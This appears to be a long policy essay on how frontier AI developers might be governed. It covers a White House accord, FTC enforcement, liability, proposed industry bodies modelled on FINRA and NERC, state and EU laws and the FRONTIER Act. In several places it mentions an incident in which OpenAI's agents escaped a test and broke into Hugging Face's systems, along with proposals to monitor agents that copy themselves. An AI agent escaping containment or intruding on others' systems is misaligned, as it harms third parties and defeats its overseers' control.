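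The part about hacking is the most demanding because it commits companies to a result. A company whose agents broke into another firm's computers would have violated the accord, whatever committees it had set up. The other three layers describe procedures, and Rugaber and colleagues found that the companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what the accord calls for. The text was only 308 words long, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, and set no penalties or deadlines.

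Two features of the accord fit less well with leaving safety to each company. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, as a consortium would. Trump also said a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was "a start" and something "that the whole industry could come to". He seems willing to accept common principles as long as each company decides how to apply them.

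Gomez's objection also applies to the accord, because Zuckerberg's preferred arrangement could favour large companies just as a consortium's rules could. AI Central argues that if Congress turned the four layers into law, the signatories would already meet the rules they had written, while smaller developers would have to build all four layers.

### Whether the government can enforce a public promise

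The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", may also have some legal force. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues that the companies' public promises give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a way to punish them for deception without any new AI law.

National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* sets out the FTC's test for deception, which dates from 1983. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, which broadly means likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. Half-truths and implied claims count, and misleading a significant minority of consumers can be enough.

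The FTC would first have to find a claim specific enough to be proved false. "We use robust controls" is hard to disprove because nobody has defined "robust", whereas investigators could check the claim that "an outside auditor tested this model's controls before release". The accord's original wording is mostly vague, and without deadlines a company that had not yet hired an auditor could say that it still meant to. The deadlines that the companies set in December help, because a company that falsely claims in January to have hired its auditor will have made a statement that investigators can check.

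A broken promise is also not necessarily deceptive. If a company intended to hire an auditor, later changed its mind and said so publicly, the FTC would struggle to show that it had misled anyone. The FTC would have a much stronger case against a company that never intended to keep its promise, or that stopped the audits but kept advertising them.

The company must also have misled consumers, but the accord is an agreement between executives and a president. The FTC could answer that Trump published it and that the text mentions giving customers and the public confidence in the technology. It is less clear whether the accord affects anyone's choices. A bank deciding whether to let an AI agent into its systems may well care about outside audits, but someone who wants help with a birthday speech probably does not know the accord exists. A company would take a bigger legal risk by repeating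 its promises in advertisements or sales contracts.

The FTC seems willing to use its powers on AI companies. In July it proposed a policy that treats secretly steering a model's answers as deception, which Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, calls "a fairly aggressive theory". On 30 September, the day after the accord, the FTC disclosed an investigation into what OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had disclosed about their agents and how they had contained those agents. But Duball noticed that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the FTC.

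The penalties may also be slow to arrive. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order and can seek fines if the company later breaks it. In 2011, Facebook (now Meta) settled charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. Its $5 billion penalty for violating the resulting order came in 2019, and eight years is a very long time in AI development.

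A more basic weakness is that the FTC can hold a company only to what it has said. It cannot hold a developer to audits the developer never promised, and precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. Under Londono's argument, the accord therefore has some force against its six signatories but almost none against anyone else. Strict enforcement would also give company lawyers a good reason to advise against signing the next accord.

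### How far liability reaches

Someone injured by an AI system can sue its developer whether or not the developer signed the accord, which makes liability a better answer than the accord to the problem of non-members. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a critic of the accord, called for "robust legal liability", along with regulation and changes to the race between developers.

Large companies do sometimes pay. A few weeks before his post, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle state lawsuits alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, according to *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Settlements can therefore be large enough to worry a board, but this one came years after children had started using the products.

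Liability law for AI is still unsettled. Anthropic told prospective investors in September that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that it was unclear which laws would apply to harm from chatbots. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the plaintiffs argue that the company is liable even if its agents acted on their own. If courts agree, developers will have more reason to control their agents. Until then, each company has to estimate what an accident would cost it, and optimistic companies may underestimate.

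Liability also weakens when the harm is greater than everything the company owns. For example, a developer with $20 billion in assets might have a model with a 2% chance of causing $300 billion in damage, and a delay costing $1 billion would cut that chance to 1%. The delay would be worthwhile for society because it would prevent an expected $3 billion of damage (1% of $300 billion). But the company can lose at most its $20 billion, so the delay would save it an expected $200 million (1% of $20 billion). A company that looked only at its own finances would release the model immediately. Liability gives Google and Meta a stronger reason for care, since they have far more to lose than this hypothetical developer, and it works worst on a small company with a powerful model.

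Some harms cannot be traced to one developer. Suppose a man planning an attack with a deadly virus gets a little help from each of three companies' chatbots, then finishes the work with an open-weight model on his own computer. The victims' families would have to show which company's answers enabled the attack. Each company could say that he would have succeeded without its chatbot, and the open-weight model might have left no record. Courts have occasionally allowed claims without such proof. In 1980 California's supreme court let women harmed by the drug DES sue several manufacturers, each for its share of the market, because nobody could tell whose pills their mothers had taken. But those pills were essentially identical, while chatbots give different answers and have different safeguards.

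Defenders of company responsibility reply that a consortium would solve neither problem, since it would not make its members richer or their models easier to trace. They add that lawmakers could instead require developers to carry insurance, as American law requires of nuclear power companies, and to keep records of what their models do. These measures would be sensible, but they are laws that bind every developer, so proposing them concedes that existing incentives are not enough.

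Supporters of this approach can also point out that companies fear more than lawsuits, since a disaster could destroy a developer's reputation and its executives' careers long before any court ruled. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in without being ordered to. This is evidence that a company can restrain itself, though OpenAI did so only after its agents had done the damage.

Their best reply is probably to doubt that such enormous harms are likely. Il Foglio notes that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in which the company had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards, and that Amodei does not explain how he got from that incident to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If most AI accidents are small and easy to trace, ordinary lawsuits will deal with most of them. But in the imaginary case above, the delay was worth its cost to society if it cut the chance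 of disaster by more than a third of a percentage point, so this reply works only if catastrophes are very unlikely.

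## The case for an industry body under government supervision

Because lawsuits come after the harm, many people want someone outside the company to check a model before release. In a supervised industry body, AI companies would pay for these checks and supply much of the expertise, while a government agency would approve the body's rules and could overrule it. The planned Standards Authority has no such agency supervising it, and the White House's plan for a supervised body stalled. But in the summer of 2026, Google and the head of its AI laboratory both described how a supervised body might work.

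### Google's proposal

In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), Google proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. A company would become a member by developing a frontier model. At first, this could mean a model trained using at least 10²⁶ floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic). That many operations would take nearly twelve days on 100,000 chips that each perform a thousand trillion a second. Google concedes that the size of a training run is a poor guide to danger, so it wants to replace this threshold soon with a test of what a model can do, such as whether it can give expert-level help to someone making a biological weapon.

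Independent directors and industry representatives would share FARO's board, though Google does not say how many seats each would get. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise FARO and would have the final veto. FARO could pay market salaries, and its staff could hold the security clearances needed to study the most dangerous AI abilities.

Audits would come in two stages. Each developer would first publish its own safety framework, including the risks that would trigger extra precautions and a plan for serious incidents. Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework, which Google calls a "procedural" audit. After FARO had adopted common standards, auditors could also carry out "substantive" audits of the models themselves. In a restaurant, a procedural audit would check whether the cooks had followed the restaurant's own roast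 chicken recipe, while a substantive audit would check the temperature of the chicken.

Google would limit what auditors see and what the public learns. Auditors would work from a fixed set of documents and see much less than the embedded evaluators to whom Amodei has promised employee-like access. The company could respond to the findings and offer a plan to fix the problems before the auditor finished the report, which would then go to FARO in confidence. Some secrecy makes sense, as it does for developers' private warnings to one another. But if nobody outside FARO knew which company had done badly, customers and insurers could not avoid it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests a sensible compromise in which the public sees ratings, the developer sees detailed findings, and the government classifies the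 details of dangerous capabilities.

Google is vague about whether a company could refuse to take part. Under the paper's proposal, companies "become FARO members" by building a frontier model, which sounds automatic, but Google's president of global affairs described the audits as "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026). The paper's examples of existing bodies do not make this clearer. One is the American Medical Association, but state medical boards license American doctors, and most doctors do not belong to the association.

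### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was clearer about making tests compulsory. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, he proposed that developers voluntarily share their frontier models with a standards body for review up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown that its tests were "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The rule could also cover foreign and open-weight models, but less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

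The standards body would set the benchmarks used to classify models as frontier models, and would update its safety tests perhaps every three months. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that companies could not train models specifically to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown. Hassabis wanted most board members to be independent and hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

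The plan attracted some surprising supporters. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Hassabis set no date for making the tests mandatory and did not say who would decide that they were good enough. A developer that opposed mandatory tests could therefore try to delay them by continuing to find fault with the voluntary ones.

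A review before release would also miss dangers that arise inside the company, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model.

### How the law binds brokers

Hassabis also used FINRA as his model. Most American brokers must join FINRA, and Mark Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that brokerage firms have no other way to register. In April 2026, FINRA (2026) told Congress that it regulated about 3,300 firms and 634,000 people who work for them.

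FINRA writes its own rules but needs approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A minor change takes effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A larger change first goes out for public comment, and the process often takes a few months. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself.

If a broker sells risky bonds to a retired customer who asked for safe ones, FINRA can investigate and fine the broker, order repayment, and impose a suspension or permanent ban. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. There is no more lenient association for a banned broker to join.

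Congress took decades to require securities firms to join their industry body. In the early 1930s the industry wrote a code of conduct that the president made binding under an emergency law. The code lost its legal force when the Supreme Court struck down that law, according to a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group. In 1938 Congress passed a new law that allowed brokers to form FINRA's predecessor. Membership was optional, but the law let the association forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. This made staying outside expensive, but some firms did so anyway, and in the 1960s the SEC began to supervise them directly. In 1983 Congress finally required nearly all of them to join.

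### How a blackout made electricity standards compulsory

The electricity industry is an even clearer comparison, because the same organisation ran first a voluntary system and then a compulsory one. Utilities set up what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, after a huge blackout in the north-east. It wrote standards for tasks such as training operators and keeping trees away from power lines, but could not fine utilities that ignored them.

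On 14 August 2003 several power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. An alarm system had failed at the local utility, FirstEnergy, so its operators did not realise how serious the problem was. The failure spread from utility to utility until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint inquiry by the two governments found that FirstEnergy had violated several of NERC's standards. Its first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties for breaking them.

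Congress passed a law in 2005 to make the grid's reliability standards mandatory. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose NERC to write and enforce them under its supervision, and the first 83 became enforceable in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The law applies to every user, owner and operator of the main grid. A utility that declines to join NERC has no vote but still has to obey the standards. This might be a better model for an AI body than FINRA, because Congress could bind Meta to the standards even if Meta didn't join.

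NERC has used its powers. After a blackout in Florida in 2008, the state's largest utility agreed to pay $25 million. But even with legal power, NERC was slow to write rules. After a freeze disabled power plants in Texas in 2011, NERC and FERC staff recommended better protection against cold. No national standard required it when a worse freeze left millions of Texans without power in February 2021. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm. A mandatory standard for cold weather took effect in 2023.

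FINRA and NERC can bind their whole industries because Congress passed laws that give them that power. Without those laws, a broker could leave FINRA and a utility could ignore NERC, as utilities could in 2003. Thomas calls the Frontier Model Forum a "proto-SRO" (SRO stands for self-regulatory organisation) that lacks statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight. FARO would also lack statutory authority and mandatory membership if it opened before Congress passed a similar law, and the government's veto over its rules would have little effect on a company that had not joined.

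### What a law for AI would need

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for such a law. The plan would build the supervising agency out of CAISI, the government's existing testing centre. The supervisor, rather than the industry body, would decide which companies the rules cover, because existing members could otherwise set the coverage to suit themselves.

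Thomas also wants to stop the industry body from writing one easy set of rules and then doing nothing. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a given subject but cannot write the standard itself, whereas the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules. He would combine these powers. The supervisor could, for example, give the AI body six months to write a rule on models that copy themselves to other computers, and impose its own if the body's rule was inadequate. Companies would have a strong reason to meet the deadline because they would rather write the rule themselves.

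Courts would also insist on real supervision. Under the private nondelegation principle, a private group cannot impose binding rules without government approval. A federal appeals court ruled against the national horse-racing authority in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission could approve or reject the authority's rules but not change them. Congress gave the commission that power within two months. In an abstract included in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), law professor Kevin Frazier finds the case for using private experts serious but warns that its advocates may not fully acknowledge such barriers. Each added layer of review also takes away some of the speed that makes an industry body attractive.

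Thomas's plan would reach foreign developers through the companies that offer their models to Americans. For example, a bank in Ohio could run a Chinese open-weight model on rented servers only if the model appeared on a register of those that had passed American tests. The bank would also have to declare that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. The Chinese developer would have no vote on the rules. A student who downloaded the same model to a laptop would probably escape these requirements, and Thomas implies as much when he says that regulation would cover businesses better than individuals. But businesses account for most use, so the gap may be tolerable except where one person with one copy could do enormous harm.

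Thomas suggests that, until Congress acts, the president sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government organise industry for national defence. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy AI from companies that did not meet the agreed standards. This would influence developers that want government contracts, but Meta, for example, makes nearly all its money from advertising and could do without them.

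### Whether the industry would control its own regulator

Even with a law, critics doubt that a body funded by the industry would be strict with it, and they can cite many examples from FINRA's record. In the 1990s Nasdaq dealers quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar, and in 1994 two economists noticed that dealers in many popular shares almost never used the odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more when it could have been 12.5 cents, so an investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares paid an extra $125. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police these dealers but had not stopped the practice.

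More recent complaints concern leniency. Kahn reports that a former head of enforcement at FINRA said some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to follow the rules properly. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. SLCG works for lawyers in securities cases, so it may be inclined to see wrongdoing, but it is hard to believe that no firm deserved it. In 2026 FINRA was extending the time between examinations of some firms from four years to six, according to FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*. Six years would be a long gap in AI, where the leading language model in 2020 was GPT-3.

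Thomas replies that a new body can learn from these failures. The SEC responded to the Nasdaq scandal by requiring more public members on the board, and FINRA's board now has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. He would give independent members a similar majority on an AI body's board, and let developers elect the industry members together so that no company owned a seat. He adds that FINRA has to watch thousands of firms, among which Bernard Madoff could hide his fraud. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, and journalists and officials already follow them closely. The SEC also missed Madoff's fraud, despite detailed warnings, so a government agency might have done no better.

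But a small membership also makes each member more powerful. FINRA's budget is about $1.3 billion, or roughly $400,000 per firm, so losing one average firm would barely affect it. If a dozen developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would supply more than 8% of the body's budget. While membership remained voluntary, any of them could threaten to stop paying.

Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and gave top ratings to many bonds that later collapsed. To avoid this conflict of interest, they propose that AI companies fund shared testing equipment but not the work of defining what "safe" means. Public-interest institutions would run the tests. Companies would also commit money and access to their models, including unreleased ones, for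 several years at a time, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

This would protect the standard-writers better than a few extra seats on a board, but somebody else would have to pay them, and Congress has given little money even to CAISI. Thomas would raise the money through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would spread the cost and give any one developer less control over the budget. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell much of that computing power and also develop models. A levy fixed by law would prevent them from withholding the money, though they could still lobby to keep the rate low.

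### What FINRA has beneath it

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), former Treasury official Graham Steele argues that self-regulation can be a small part of a wider system of regulation but cannot replace it. He also warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense. The Roosevelt Institute, the progressive think tank that published his post, added in *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026) that self-regulation "cannot replace real democratic oversight".

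FINRA enforces federal securities laws as well as its own rules, but Congress has never passed a comparable set of laws about frontier models. As Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, an AI body with FINRA's structure would therefore have to invent most of the rules it enforced, with help from the companies it was supposed to police.

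The financial crisis also directly tested voluntary supervision. From 2004 the largest American investment banks could choose to let the SEC supervise their whole business. In September 2008, after Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt and two of the others had sold themselves to avoid failing, the SEC's chairman ended the programme and blamed the banks' freedom to opt out. That freedom was part of the problem, but the SEC's own inspector general also found that its staff had seen warning signs at one of the banks, Bear Stearns, and had not made it reduce its risks. So a voluntary first phase like Hassabis's could fail because a developer leaves, or because the supervisor hesitates to upset developers who might leave.

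Thomas answers criticism like Steele's by arguing that Congress cannot write good technical rules for AI in advance, because rules written for today's models would soon be out of date. Congress can instead create the institution and let experts fill in the details, subject to the government's veto. This is a fair reply about details such as which tests to run, but it is weaker on the basic question of how much risk the public should accept in exchange for faster progress. That is a political choice, and engineers at AI companies have no special right to make it. Congress could settle that question in the law and leave the tests to the industry body.

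Supporters also doubt that an ordinary agency could do the job. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article, adds that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier for companies to challenge agencies' rules. Presidents can now dismiss the heads of agencies that were once independent, but they could not dismiss the board of a private body. This protection is only partial, because a president who wanted weak rules could appoint a supervisor who rejected all the strong ones.

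### Auditing without settled tests

All these plans need a reliable way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models soon score so highly on a benchmark that it no longer distinguishes between them, test results often lack uncertainty estimates, and a certificate is weak evidence about a system that its developer changes the following month. NERC has an easier task because an inspector can measure the distance between a tree and a power line.

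A model can pass a safety test and still comply with many dangerous requests after release. Suppose testers make 300 such requests and the model refuses them all. If it would really comply with 1% of them, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the testers can be fairly confident only that the true failure rate is below 1%. If people made 100,000 similar requests after release, the model could still comply with nearly 1,000 of them. This estimate also assumes that the testers' requests resemble those of real criminals, who may be more inventive.

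Google's plan to begin with procedural audits is partly a response to this problem. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on one day, and they want the body to say openly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. But procedural audits, like those under the White House accord, cannot catch a company whose own tests are too easy. A FARO certificate could do more harm than no certificate if the public took it as proof of safety.

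Immature tests are a good reason to wait before requiring models to pass them for release, because a bad test could block a harmless model or give a dangerous one government approval. But they are a much weaker reason to keep the whole system voluntary. Congress could require every frontier developer to submit its models and records for examination now, and decide later what counts as passing. The examiners would then gain practice on all the frontier models, including those of developers that would never have volunteered.

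## The case for a regulator and laws that bind every developer

Congress would have to pass a law to require every frontier developer to submit to examination. Some people would go further and give a public agency the power to stop a release. Their first argument is that companies can stay outside voluntary schemes. *Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, points out that developers now submit models to the government's testing centre by choice and can stop at any time. A law would apply to Meta whether or not Zuckerberg agreed with it.

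### What a public authority can do

A regulator can also make a company hand over evidence. According to a panellist quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*, the outsiders who reviewed the Hugging Face break-in worked unpaid and without access to files, so they left basic questions unanswered. A consortium could have asked OpenAI for those files, but a regulator with the right powers could have fined the company if it refused.

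Governments also answer to people who are not customers of AI companies. A patient whose hospital loses its computers to an AI agent may never have bought an AI product, but she can vote. In October 2026 Altman told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). He may be right, since people accept some road deaths for the convenience of driving, but legislatures, rather than car makers, decide how much of that risk to allow when they set speed limits.

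Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under Obama, has made this argument most persistently, in several pieces for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published in September, Wheeler (2026) wants to ensure that AI laboratories make decisions with the public interest in mind. In an earlier piece, *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, Wheeler and Blair Levin argue that without enforceable standards for everyone, some companies will cut corners and leave the rest of society to bear the damage. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, Wheeler adds that "power does not regulate itself" and asks whether the companies or democratic institutions will write the rules. In October he objected to the White House accord because it leaves developers free to decide how much oversight they get.

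Wheeler's argument is strongest on who should decide how much risk is acceptable. It is weaker on whether a government would decide well. A legislature that listens mostly to large donors might not serve the patient in the hospital either.

### Amodei's aviation agency

In June 2026, three months before his essay on pacing, Amodei proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An aircraft maker must show that a new design meets the FAA's safety standards before airlines can carry passengers in it, and the FAA can ground the aircraft later if it proves dangerous. Amodei wants frontier models to go through technical testing and audits, and the government to block or reverse the release of any that fail.

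The agency would have this blocking power from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, whereas Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews. By contrast, OpenAI's plan from the same month would not let the evaluator block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* limits the power to models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm and warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed" regulation. Anthropic would also assign assessors to developers at random so that a developer could not choose a lenient one, according to Pielemeier and colleagues.

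The FAA's record is mixed. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf, and it grounded the aircraft only after China, the European Union and others had done so. But once it acted, every American airline had to stop flying the MAX, and none could fly it again until the FAA approved the repairs 20 months later. An industry association could have recommended the same, but an airline short of aircraft could have ignored it.

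### What the law already requires

Frontier developers already have some binding duties, mostly from two American states and the European Union. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the threshold Google suggested for its industry body, 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" at a tenth of that threshold. It gives developers of less powerful general-purpose models lighter duties, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data.

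| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest duties fall on | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with annual revenue over $500 million | The same | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, file a statement of ownership | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the model against theft |
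| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026, older models have until August 2027 |

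A company with revenue of $200 billion a year could face a European fine of up to $6 billion. California's fine is $1 million, which the same company takes in in less than three minutes. That fine alone gives a large company little reason to obey California's law, though it might still do so to avoid the publicity of a lawsuit.

None of the three laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, which comes closest to Amodei's proposal. California and New York mostly require large developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves. A company can therefore comply by following a weak framework, much as it could pass one of Google's "procedural" audits.

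Illinois went further by enacting the first requirement for annual outside audits of large AI models, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Beier and MacCarthy's *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (2026). The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) pointed out, and the state laws still stood at the end of November.

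### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not yet passed a comparable law. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, as California does, and to hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow those frameworks.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds "independent verification" for the very largest frontier developers, those that have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. An outside organisation would judge whether a developer's framework is good enough as well as whether the developer follows it. The Commerce Department would license the verifiers, which would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for assessing developers.

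If a verifier found that a company could not properly monitor its agents, the verifier would send its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The company would have 14 days to say what it planned to do, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that was enough. The company would then have to send the government a summary that included the verifier's opinion. These reports would come at least every six months and would cover models that the company used only internally, like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. A company that denied the verifier access could face a fine of up to $1 million a day.

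The verifier must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under one reading of that test, a model with expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion. Many people would not accept that gamble, particularly if the benefits went to someone else. Although Congress would set the principle, as critics of self-regulation want, verifiers would make the estimates that decide most cases.

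The developer would also choose and pay its verifier, which is a weaker safeguard than Anthropic's random assignment. The bill tries to offset this by letting the government revoke a verifier's licence if a model it assessed turns out to be too risky, unless the verifier warned about the problem and the company ignored the warning. But the bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Its section on verification sets no explicit fine for rejecting a verifier's advice, although later regulations might make some corrections compulsory.

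The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order could last up to 45 days, and later ones 90 days at a time. A company that disobeyed could face a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. This power is narrower than that of Amodei's agency, because the bill would not require models to pass a government test before release.

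The government has already restricted models without such a law. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which cut off public access to them, according to the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders, and the company would get a hearing at which the government had to justify the order. Even a developer that dislikes regulation might prefer that process to receiving a letter from the Commerce Department with no explanation.

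In December the bill was still in committee, and Trahan was rewriting it. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered. The outline she released on 19 November would allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her new version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

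The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate and far short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. Even if the bill passes quickly, the July text would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write rules for verifiers, and then give the largest developers up to a year to comply after the department licenses the first verifier.

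### Whether voluntary rules keep laws away

Companies may set voluntary rules partly to avoid stricter laws. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains how this could happen with pollution. Citizens who want a law must spend time and money organising and lobbying for it. Companies can prevent this by voluntarily cutting pollution just enough that the law no longer seems worth the effort.

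A simplified version with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose a strict testing law would be worth $100 million to the public, and a campaign for it would cost $10 million and have an 80% chance of success. If the companies would otherwise do nothing, the value of campaigning is

0.8 × $100 million − $10 million = $70 million

If the companies volunteer for testing worth $71 million, the public has no reason to campaign for the strict law. The companies avoid that law, the public is slightly better off than it would have expected to be after a campaign, and both sides save the cost of campaigning. Maxwell and his co-authors identified conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone better off in this way. So a voluntary scheme can serve the public even if the companies' only motive is to prevent a law.

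The result depends on how strong the threat of regulation is. If the companies' lobbyists cut the campaign's chance of success to 40%, campaigning is worth only $30 million, and testing worth $31 million will prevent the campaign. The paper also found supporting evidence in American data on toxic chemicals. Companies cut their releases more in places where the threat of regulation was greater. The economists measured that threat by membership of conservation groups.

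The public can still lose if it misjudges what it is getting. Companies might promise testing worth $71 million and deliver $20 million, or test properly only until the campaigners stopped pressing them. Citizens would then have to organise again. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, suspects something similar of Meta. She writes in *Slippery slop* that the company's experiments in self-governance from about 2018 seemed meant mainly to forestall government scrutiny, and that trials later revealed it had hidden evidence of harm to children. Gabriela Ramos, in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, says that Amodei's proposals could likewise be an attempt to pre-empt regulation. That is harder to believe of Amodei, who had asked three months earlier for an agency with power over his own products.

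The threat of government regulation may now be too weak to get much out of AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) argues that firms in other industries regulate themselves partly because they fear the government will step in, and that the American government no longer seems able to make that threat credibly in AI. The signatories of the White House accord set their first deadlines a month after the Democrats' victory, which fits the idea that companies respond to the threat of regulation, though they might have set the same deadlines anyway.

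The opposite claim is that voluntary practice gives legislators something to turn into law. For example, Anthropic published a framework for managing catastrophic risks in September 2023, OpenAI and Google followed, and sixteen companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to do the same. In September 2025 California's SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. According to the law's findings, major developers had already adopted the practice voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

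California's experience shows that voluntary rules do not always prevent a law, and two years is a fairly short wait for one. But the companies' practice seems to have influenced how demanding the law was. California required developers to publish and follow their frameworks, which the leading ones said they already did, and let each company choose the level of risk it would accept. Voluntary rules can therefore speed up a law but also weaken it, because legislators find it easier to copy what companies do than to require something new.

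### What critics of a regulator say

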